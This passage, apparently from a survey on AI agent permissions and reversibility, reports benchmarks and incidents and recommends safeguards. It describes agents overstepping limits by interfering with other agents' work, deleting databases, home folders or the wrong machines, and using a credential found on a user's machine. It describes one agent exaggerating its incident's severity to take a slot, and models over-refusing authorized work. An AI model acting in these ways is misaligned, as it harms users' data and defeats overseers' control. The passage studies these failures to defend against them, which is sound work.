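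| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same permissions throughout, but they never interfered unless the list suggested it. A company could easily act on this by keeping other people's records out of the options it shows an agent, and by not rewarding agents for beating one another. The scenario is rather artificial, though. The agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of the 1,247 runs, so it may have had little to lose.

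Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs between them. But each had only 10 runs in the comparable condition of a second simulation, where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered in 9 runs out of 10, and Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. The newer models mentioned harm or fairness in about 88% of their refusals, and mentioned whose work it was in only about 28%. A model that holds back because an action would hurt someone may still take an unauthorized action that looks harmless, like deleting a few promotional emails.

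The second simulation also showed how an agent can do harm while staying within its assignment. Two agents each had to resolve a security incident by a deadline, and competed for a single slot that went to the more severe incident. Without protection, Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and in 15 the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. Software that blocked any action on someone else's incident brought both numbers to zero. When a second model did the blocking instead, the interference also stopped, but in one run an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident, took the slot and made the other miss its deadline. The agent was authorized to edit that record, so checking whose record it was could not detect the exaggeration.

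### Labels, instructions and training

The simplest remedy when agents choose needlessly strong tools is to tell them which tools are strong. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried this on all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios with eight models (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). They added a short label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". For comparison, they also tested an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, the instruction and labels together, and labels in the same format that gave only the tool's response time. In this version of the test, every low-privilege tool fails on the first call and works on the second, so an agent never needs a stronger one.

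The results for Qwen3.5-397B, where the labels had their largest effect, show both what they achieve and where they fall short:

| Added for the agent | Used a strong tool before trying all the weak ones (%) | Used a strong tool at any point (%) | Finished without a strong tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Response times | 42.5 | 78.7 | 19.5 |
| Privilege labels | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
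| Instruction | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |

Labels alone halved the problem by ToolPrivBench's own measure, shown in the second column. But the measure doesn't count the use of a strong tool once the agent has tried each weak tool once, and most of the improvement came from agents that did this and then used a strong tool anyway. In one scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels used a strong tool after one error. With labels, it used the same tool after three errors. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first weak tool and succeeded.

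Combining the two raised the share of scenarios finished without a strong tool for seven of the eight models. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, completed 45.2% of tasks when it saw the labels, down from 82.0%, often because it called tools that didn't exist. Unlike most of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever used a strong tool, but without added help it finished only 19.9% of scenarios, because it usually tried each weak tool once, reported the errors and stopped. The instruction, which recommends retrying, raised this to 32.0%.

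Labels are easy to add and would suit the mail-order company, which could mark its deletion tool as far more powerful than its order lookup. They don't have to be perfect. In a smaller test on two models, they kept most of their effect when Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the label values with random numbers. But the agent reads labels as ordinary text, so the company has to make sure an attacker can't write them.

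Training can teach a model to prefer weaker tools. Yang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on examples of an agent weighing up its tools, then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at practice tasks. Attempts scored highest if they succeeded with weak tools and lowest if they used a strong tool without trying a weak one. Qwen3-8B's failure rate on ToolPrivBench fell from about 65% to 27%, a larger drop than a prompt produced, and its scores on three general tests barely changed. The training scenarios didn't overlap with the test but followed the same design, so the model may have learned this type of puzzle better than the general principle of least privilege.

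A second training experiment, from August 2026, tests that worry directly. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes a method that rates every action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing things, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area, and leaving lasting effects. Each task has a sufficient level z_req on each dimension. If z is the highest level the agent reached, its excess is

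excess = max(z − z_req, 0)

so an agent loses nothing for writing a file when the task requires it, but loses points for writing one when the task was only to read a bug report. Completing the task earns the largest part of the score, which stops the model from getting a good score by doing nothing.

A run counts as a "safe success" if the model finishes the task correctly without using excess authority. Training on 1,500 tasks raised a 4-billion-parameter model's safe success rate on held-out tasks from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of this 34-point gain came from finishing more tasks. Less than 4 points came from the drop in runs that succeeded but used excess authority, from 4.56% to 0.79%. The 98.48% result is from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.63%, while the other two reached about 86%.

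The restraint hardly carried over to ToolPrivBench, where the trained model failed 45.0% of the time and the untrained one 45.2%. Adding a least-privilege instruction lowered those rates to 37.9% and 41.2%. After training on 400 more tasks, half of them in ToolPrivBench's style, the trained model failed 38.05% of the time without the instruction and 26.65% with it. Training seems to work best in situations that resemble the practice tasks. Since nobody can list every situation in advance, a trained agent still needs limits outside the model.

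### Agents that ask or hold back too much

An agent that refuses everything never oversteps, so a fair test must also count needless caution. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the right response to each scenario.

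Models declined to act in 19.4% to 29.0% of the cases where most of the students would have acted, and acted in 20.2% to 58.8% of the cases where most would not have. Judged against the student majority, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrongly acted least often and wrongly held back most often, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly held back least often and wrongly acted 54.8% of the time. The students agreed unanimously on only 79 scenarios, so some of these apparent errors are differences of opinion.

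Pochampally also wrote 48 pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, the agent either moves a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Models acted less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. These figures are rough because about half of the pairs on reversibility and stakes also changed something else. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to how often models acted, which is worrying for tools that send email.

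When Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, every model asked the user less often than it had when assessing the proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the second didn't show the proposed action. But a company shouldn't assume that an agent will ask before sending a mass mailing just because it said in a test that it would.

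When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit written rule, they chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. Qu and colleagues similarly found that clearly stating the user's consent nearly eliminated overeager actions in some tests. Writing down the rules therefore seems well worth doing, provided that the agent can still see them later, unlike Yue's instruction, which was explicit but dropped out of the conversation.

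*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 106 workplace decisions, many based on public scandals. Almost all the errors were on the side of caution. Models wrongly held back authorized work in 28.1% of cases and wrongly allowed unsafe work in 1.0%.

The hardest cases looked like a famous failure but came with evidence that the action was fine. One pair of cases is based on Australia's Robodebt scandal. In the first, an agent is about to send unlawful debt notices to 12,400 people, and every model correctly stopped it. In the second, the agent has one notice to send, and signed checks confirm that it is lawful and accurate, but the model still stopped it in 24 of the 30 combinations. Across all such pairs, models were right 98.5% of the time about the scandals and 63.8% of the time about the harmless lookalikes.

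The size of the caution problem depends on who decides the right answer. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three independent raters, the rate of wrongful holds rose to 41.1%, but the gap between scandals and lookalikes shrank from about 35 points to 4. They also told every model to ask when an action was materially risky, and listed external, sensitive and costly actions as examples, so a model that held back a debt notice may have been following that instruction.

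Serdar and Mertayak's 1.0% is far below the rates of wrongful action in DelegationBench and AuthorizationBench. The most likely explanation is that their unsafe cases were conspicuous, because the evidence contained a warning sign and the model had no other task. Most oversteps happen during routine work, where an extra deletion looks like part of the job. The same agent could therefore bother its user about a lawful debt notice and then delete the only copy of the passwords during a cleanup.

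Needless caution may still cost little if someone reviews what the agent holds back. As an illustration, suppose the office assistant handled email with SteerBench-Work's error rates, so that it held back 28% of the good emails and 99% of the bad ones. With the earlier figures for the value and risk of an email, sending all 100 daily drafts gains the company $30 a day on average. Holding emails back at those rates raises the gain to about $36 if nobody checks the held emails, and to about $43 if an employee checks them at the same cost and with the same accuracy as in the earlier example.

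## Which actions can be undone

When an agent oversteps, the loss depends largely on whether anyone can undo what it did. Suppose the office assistant deletes a customer record. The assistant can't restore it, but a database administrator can restore it from last night's backup until a newer backup replaces that one. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on the state of the system beforehand, who tries to undo it and when.

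Researchers in automated planning have studied part of this question. *POLAR* (2026) restates the field's classical definition, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) calls that sequence a reverse plan and defines reversibility relative to a set of starting states, because a plan that works from one state may fail from another. Deciding whether there is a single plan that works from every state is NP-complete even if the plan has to be fairly short, which means no known method solves all large cases quickly.

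Undoing an action can also cost more than it is worth. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that places an order and then needs the item back in its cart. Each step costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it to the cart, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the total is 12. Both totals assume the item doesn't sell out before the agent can add it to the cart. If it does, the agent has to search again. The agent will eventually succeed if each attempt has some chance of working, but there is no upper limit on the cost.

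Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish a recovery that takes little effort but might not work from a guaranteed limit on the effort recovery takes, and suggest that a person may need to approve actions without an acceptable limit. They checked 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and proved that such a limit exists for 383. Their tests couldn't classify another 813, even though these problems, unlike a company's software, come with complete rules for what every action does.

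### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, apply the idea to the tool calls of AI agents. They set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the full prior state.
2. The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

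An action may be impossible to undo even when only one of the conditions for undoing it is missing. An assistant that may delete records but not create them can't restore a deleted record, even if it has a perfect copy. If an assistant mistakenly changes the delivery address on an order and the courier collects the parcel an hour later, the assistant can restore the old address in the database, but the parcel will still go to the wrong house.

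Canonaco and colleagues' work on planning helps explain why the system must record the prior state. They show that if an action overwrites a value without first requiring it to have a specific value, no single undo procedure can work from every starting state. For example, if an assistant changes two orders with different addresses to the same new address, the orders no longer show which old address each one had. Saving the old addresses beforehand lets the system restore them.

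### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. The examples here apply them to the mail-order company.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up order 4471 |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Deleting an internal record that the harness has copied and the assistant can write back |
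| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Issuing a refund that the assistant can cancel within an hour for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting a record that only an administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make it good | Emailing the customer list to a stranger |

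The same deletion tool appears in R1 and R3, and it would belong in R4 if no copy existed. A tool's name is therefore not enough to determine its class. A call with several effects gets the class of its worst one, and a tool that the system doesn't recognise gets R4. The classes apply only when a call does what the agent requested, so they don't cover accidents like the misread backslash in the Cursor bug report.

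Waghmare and Sufi put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. A routine reply to a customer gets the same class as a leak of the customer list, because the company can't take back either one. The class therefore doesn't measure how bad an action is, and Waghmare and Sufi say that it can't replace a judgement of severity.

### A second classification, and a ratio

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) presents a similar scheme but starts from a different problem, which is that users change their minds while an agent is working. In its notation, exec(a) is the effect of action a on the outside world, ∘ means doing one thing after another, and id means no change.

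| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | exec(a) ∘ exec(a) = exec(a), with no change to the world | Reading a file |
| Reversible (R) | Some action a⁻¹ exists with exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable (K) | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves an acceptable state | Sending an email, then a correction |
| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment |

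The formula for class I is too loose. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, so deletion satisfies the formula too. The class therefore has to be defined by the condition in words, that the action changes nothing.

Zhai and colleagues class email as K, while Waghmare and Sufi class it as R4. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, follows Zhai and colleagues in treating a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. The right class seems to depend on the email's content. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo sending a password to a stranger. R4 is the safer default for software that can't judge what an email reveals, though it would put all 100 of the assistant's daily emails in the most serious class.

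Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (number of available tools in class I or R) / (number of available tools)

Three of the office assistant's six tools only read data. If the harness saves a copy before each deletion, the deletion tool counts as reversible and ρ is 4/6, or about 0.67. Without the copies, ρ is 0.5.

The ratio counts an agent's tools rather than how often the agent uses them, which limits what the ratio can predict. Zhai and colleagues infer that in a run of n actions, at least (1 − ρ) × n on average will be hard or impossible to undo. That doesn't follow if the agent makes 20 lookups for every refund. Their test tasks have 12 to 15 steps, and the first eight are always harmless or reversible, so at most seven can be hard or impossible to undo. For a 15-step task and a ratio of 0.25, the formula would give at least 11.

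These tests measured how well an agent coped when the user made a request that conflicted with something it had already done, such as asking for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. The agent went back only as far as the earliest conflicting action, compensated for what it had done since, and made a new plan. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table compares these scores with those of an agent that knew about the change from the start.

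| Reversibility ratio | Knew from the start | Had to go back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 0.44 |

The gap widened sharply once the agent had any tools whose effects it couldn't fully undo, but it didn't keep widening as the ratio fell. This supports Zhai and colleagues' main claim that an agent's flexibility depends on whether it can undo its actions, but gives little reason to use the ratio as a measure of risk. A single tool that can email the customer list matters more than the share of tools it represents.

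### Hard cases

Restoring a system to its earlier state doesn't always undo an action's effects. Suppose the company also lets the assistant post on its public page, and the assistant publishes a complaint with the customer's full name, then deletes it ten minutes later. The page looks the same as before, but anyone could have read or copied the post in those ten minutes. Waghmare and Sufi class the post as irreversible for that reason. A visitor count of zero for that period might justify a milder classification, if the company trusts the count.

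A refund to the wrong customer becomes harder to undo once the payment settles. Before then, the assistant may be able to cancel it. Afterwards, the company has to ask the customer to return the money, and the customer may refuse. Zhai and colleagues and *Task-State Governance* both treat settled payments as irreversible. Yet the company knows in advance that a wrong refund on order 4471 can't cost much more than 60 euros. It could reasonably accept that risk more readily than the risk of an agent shutting down the online shop for a day, even if restarting the shop takes one command.

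Changes to access rights can also look easier to undo than they are, because the setting is easy to change back. If the assistant mistakenly gives a contractor access to the customer database, one call withdraws the access but doesn't delete anything the contractor copied in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to access in R3, however simple the reversal. They acknowledge that R3 therefore mixes changes placed there by this rule with cases where recovery does need a person. A reliable access log could separate them, since a permission that nobody used before it was withdrawn probably did no harm.

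It is even harder to undo an agent's reading of a secret. Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into the outside world and the agent's own context, meaning the conversation and what the agent has learned. They consider the context always reversible because the harness can cut the conversation back to an earlier point. That works well when the agent has misunderstood something, but if it has read a password, copies may remain in the harness's logs, on the model provider's servers, or in a note the agent wrote. The company using the agent can compensate by changing the password, which takes little and predictable effort, but it has no such remedy if the agent has read a customer's medical history.

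Reading the password increases the harm that later actions can do, even though it looks like R0 because the file stays the same. Fetching a web page is normally R0 too, but the request can send the password out. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore keeps track of the session. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out becomes R4 (irreversible), unless every destination is on an approved list.

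Small reversible steps can also add up to a change that nobody can fully undo. Suppose the assistant relabels 5,000 complaints, one at a time, from "lost" or "late" to "delivery problem", and the harness saves every old label. Each step is R1 when the assistant takes it. Over the next month, staff file 400 new complaints under the new label, and a manager uses the totals to negotiate with the courier. Restoring the 5,000 old labels wouldn't fix the 400 new complaints, which never had an old label, or reopen the negotiation. Software that classifies one call at a time would have classified every step as R1. The recovery experiments in *Can You Undo It?* show the same problem on a small scale, where restoring the original state erased a colleague's later work.

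### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. They then compared their labels with the hints that MCP tools can carry about their behaviour, and with a review in which Sufi rated a sample of the tools.

| Class in the registry | Tools | Share (%) | Hints gave the same class | Reviewer gave the same class |
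|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| All | 536 | 100 | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

Most tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, more than half (115) make changes that can't be undone (R4). These figures count the tools that servers offer, not how often agents use them.

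The hints are four yes-or-no answers about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties (an "open world") (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool has no hints, the standard assumes that it can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly and is open-world. Waghmare and Sufi use the hints to sort tools into classes, with read-only tools in R0. Of the rest, open-world tools go in R4, destructive closed-world tools in R3 and other closed-world tools in R1.

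Converting the hints to classes gave a different class from the registry's for 118 of 481 tools, or 24.5%. This is not the hints' error rate, because they were never meant to record whether someone can undo an action. No combination of hints can produce R2, so all 13 comparable tools in that class had to differ. In 81 of the 118 cases, the conversion put a tool in R4 that the registry had placed lower, usually because the tool was marked "open-world". That hint means the tool reaches outside parties, which doesn't make its effects permanent. Ten tools are more troubling, because the hints mark them as read-only and the registry marks them as irreversible. Model Context Protocol warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so software should trust hints only from servers it has other reasons to trust.

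The registry's labels can't be treated as correct answers either. They are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. The review doesn't establish how good the labels are, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. Agreement between the review and the labels could therefore reflect a shared mistake, and some of the disagreements came from errors in the AI's suggestions.

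The 75 matches in 148 also come from a sample that included every R1 and R2 tool, although these are rare and hard to classify. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match rate from 51% to about 74%. The difference shows how much the rate depends on the sample, though neither figure measures accuracy. Some of the disagreement also arises because the registry ignores incidental notifications, such as an automatic message to colleagues when a ticket changes, and a reviewer who counts them will choose a higher class. Sufi chose a higher class than the registry in 67 of the 73 mismatches.

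The hints and the reviewer both mostly agreed with the registry on R0 and R4. Most people can tell that a lookup is harmless and a leak is permanent. On the three classes in between, the hints agreed with the registry on 10 of 80 tools and the reviewer on 17. A permission rule based on reversibility would be most useful for these middle classes, where the labels are least dependable.

### Earlier work on learning agents

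Researchers were studying irreversible actions well before language models could call tools. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, where the score for an action is called a reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to avoid needless damage without anyone having to list every kind of damage. They start from how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

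R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a way of choosing actions, N is the number of steps it takes to reach y, E is the average over chance, and γ is at most 1 and makes distant states count for less. If γ is exactly 1, R is simply the best available chance of ever reaching y. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, over all possible states z:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

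|S| is the number of states. The agent's reward at each step falls by β × d, where β sets how much side effects matter. With γ = 1, suppose there are 100 states and the agent could have reached all of them from the baseline. If it breaks a vase and can now reach only 60, the penalty d is 0.4. A simpler penalty would consider only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, but it would give the maximum of 1 for breaking one vase or a hundred, so after the first the agent would have no reason to be careful.

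The choice of baseline mattered just as much. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, it took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a diner couldn't eat it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent may undo its good work. In another test, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and by counting delayed effects.

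Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, instead had an agent learn to clean up after itself. A forward policy learns the task while a reset policy learns to return to the starting state. The agent may take an action a in state s only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

where Q_reset is the reset policy's estimate of how well a reset would go afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, Q_reset is the estimated probability of success. When the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over before the agent acts.

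In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the task. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck with half the usual number of resets. Later, *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) described agents that estimate how easily they can reverse an action. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to recognise irreversible states and ask a person for help.

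Some of this applies to the office assistant. Its harness could estimate the chance that a record can be restored, and refuse to delete it if that chance is below a threshold. It could also treat losing 50,000 records as worse than losing one, which a label of "irreversible" doesn't do. By the sushi test, undoing the assistant's mistake should return the company to where it would have been without the mistake, with colleagues' later work intact, rather than to the state of the database that morning.

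The learning methods carry over less well. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one, but a company can't let an agent destroy databases as training. Their method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass does more harm than pushing a block out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states, which is feasible only in tiny grid worlds, and relied on a simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing.

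Disclosure is probably the biggest difference between reversing actions in a simulation and reversing them in the real world. In a simulation, the agent can compare its current state with the starting state and confirm that nothing has changed. A company can restore every record in its database and still cannot check what a stranger has read.

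## Building undo into the systems an agent works on

Whether a company can undo an agent's mistake depends largely on what the company set up beforehand. The techniques for making actions reversible mostly predate AI agents, and each can fail in a different way.

### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment. Before the assistant changes a record, the harness copies it, confirms that the copy exists and then allows the change. If the change was wrong, the harness writes the copy back. Companies also take scheduled snapshots of whole databases, which can undo mistakes nobody foresaw but don't include changes made since the last snapshot. If snapshots are daily and a mistake happens at a random time, restoring the last one loses 12 hours of work on average.

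Snapshots also expire. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, keeps daily snapshots for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If a customer notices a mistake after ten days, the daily snapshots from before it are gone, and the last weekly one taken before it may be up to a week older.

Restoring a snapshot can destroy other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files, some of which a simulated colleague edited after the agent did. They compared three ways to undo the agent's edit: restoring the whole saved file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file after the agent, and a three-way merge. The merge uses the saved copy to identify the agent's changes and removes only those.

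| After the agent's edit | Whole file | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Edit undone | Edit undone | Edit undone |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Edit undone, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept |

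Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests where there was any, with identical results for four versions of the file. When the harness couldn't save a copy first, it did not apply the agent's edit. The tests were scripted and nobody wrote at the same moment, so they illustrate how undo fails but don't measure how often.

The same loss is harder to spot in a database. In one test, the agent created a table, a colleague added a row, and the harness undid the agent's action by deleting the table, which deleted the row too. The database then matched its original state, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown a successful undo. The database's own rollback command didn't restore changed values, because it cancels only changes that aren't yet final, and the tool had already made each change final.

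A conditional reversal worked better. The harness restored an old value only if the row still held what the agent had written. This undid the agent's change when the colleague had changed a different row, and did nothing when the colleague had changed the same one. If the office assistant had relabelled 5,000 complaints, this rule would restore the old label on each complaint whose label nobody had changed since, and leave the rest for a person.

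### Version control

Git stores each saved version of a project as a commit. The usual way to undo an agent's latest commit is to move the branch, the line of versions a team is working on, back by one commit. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this worked for an ordinary commit. But when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two branches, the undo restored the files but lost the markers that record a merge in progress. If someone then committed again, Git would no longer record that the two branches had been joined.

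Moving the branch back by one commit also went wrong when a colleague had committed after the agent. It removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the newest prevented this.

Git can't restore work that nobody has committed. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user asked the model to delete remote machines 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find them, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7, stopped their programs and deleted their working files. Uncommitted work on one of them may be permanently lost. Commits offer little protection if the agent can delete the repository, as the loss of the stock-options software suggests. A copy on another server helps only if the agent can't rewrite that copy too.

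### Working on a copy

An agent can also work on a copy instead of the original. The harness makes the copy, a person or program reviews the agent's changes, and the harness applies the accepted ones to the original. Railway offers a version of this for changes to a customer's servers. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that these changes wait in a list, and a user can discard any of them before the rest take effect.

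This fails if the copy still connects to the original. In the stock-options case, the test environment contained junctions that led back to the live files. A similar mistake seems to have caused several deletions by GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Willison quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who found that the model had most commonly tried to make a temporary folder by redirecting the user's home folder setting, then deleted the real home folder. It usually had full access and no sandbox.

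Working on a copy doesn't prevent outside effects either, since an email sent from a test system still reaches a real customer. The original may also change while the agent works, so applying the agent's result to it again raises the problem of merging with a colleague's edits.

An unsent draft in a web form is a working copy of sorts, and an agent that closes the tab may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs containing drafts and then reopened them:

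| How the page kept the draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Full text | Full text | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved in the browser at every change | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Plain text box, saved only after the first edit | Full text | Full text | First edit only |
| Formatted-text editor, no saving | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The browsers ran under different conditions, so the differences may not come from the browsers. Entering the page's address again, instead of reopening the closed tab, lost every unsaved draft in all three. In Chromium and Firefox, even drafts saved at every change were missing after a restart with a fresh browser profile. An agent that starts each session with a fresh profile would lose its drafts, so it should keep them somewhere more durable, such as the mailbox's drafts folder.

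### Delayed sending and deletion

A delay makes an action reversible for a while. When an agent deletes something, the service hides the data but erases it only after a set time. Outgoing email can wait in a queue for ten minutes, during which the employee can cancel it. A queue also makes large mistakes easier to see, because the harness can raise an alarm if a thousand near-identical emails are waiting.

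The delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice. If the assistant deletes the order records at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends at six on Sunday evening, before the office opens.

Undo also has to cover every route to the action. Railway delayed deletion by 48 hours when customers deleted a volume (the storage that holds a database) through its website, but deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. On 13 April 2026 a customer lost a volume this way. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway (2026) extended the delay to its API only after an agent deleted the PocketOS database later that month.

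Even now the delay applies when someone deletes a whole volume or project, but not when they delete data inside a database, because that leaves the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a database command asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received, and was told that these were "two very different scenarios" because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume.

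### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the PocketOS data loss to 24 April 2026. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, which is meant to be separate from the live one. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to Railway deleted both the database and its backups.

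The credential was a Railway access token that the agent had found on the user's machine. Abdelwahab writes that it had account scope, the broadest kind, which gives access to everything in a customer's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process made the broadest token the easiest to create. The separation between staging and production therefore depended on the agent not looking for another token.

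Crane wrote that the request had deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab writes that it made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data. The forum reply about the other customer's loss attributes the recovery to a snapshot.

PocketOS was therefore lucky that Railway held a copy that PocketOS's token apparently couldn't delete. PocketOS could hardly have planned on that, since Railway's API documentation described such deletions as permanent. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

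An agent's credentials must therefore not give it access to the backups. The PocketOS agent found its token by itself, so this rule has to cover every credential the agent can find as well as the ones it was given. The mail-order company could run its backups from a separate account that reads the database, and keep that account's keys off any machine the assistant uses. If the harness has to save copies itself, its credential should let it add copies but not change or delete them.

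The rule also helps against other failures. In 2024, with no AI involved, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that copies in other regions of Google's cloud didn't prevent the loss, but a backup with another company saved the data.

A backup that an agent can't reach may still be incomplete or hard to use. In July 2026 the developer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a small set of test data to use on his own computer. The model produced the data, but then cleared the tables of his production database. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 13 July. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the model blamed "destructive integration tests" it had run by mistake. The model couldn't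 restore a backup automatically, but 鹭羽 reports that Lemos had made one by hand an hour before. That would limit his loss to about an hour of changes, though only because he happened to make a backup that day.

Reports of another loss in October 2026 blamed an agent, probably wrongly. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) noted that AI's role was disputed. According to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026), the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found human error with no AI involved.

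The case is still a useful lesson about backups because the production company had one that didn't work. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, reports that the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. A company can check that a backup works by restoring it to a spare machine from time to time. Railway recommends that customers also export their own copies of a database, partly because these are easy to test.

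### Compensating transactions

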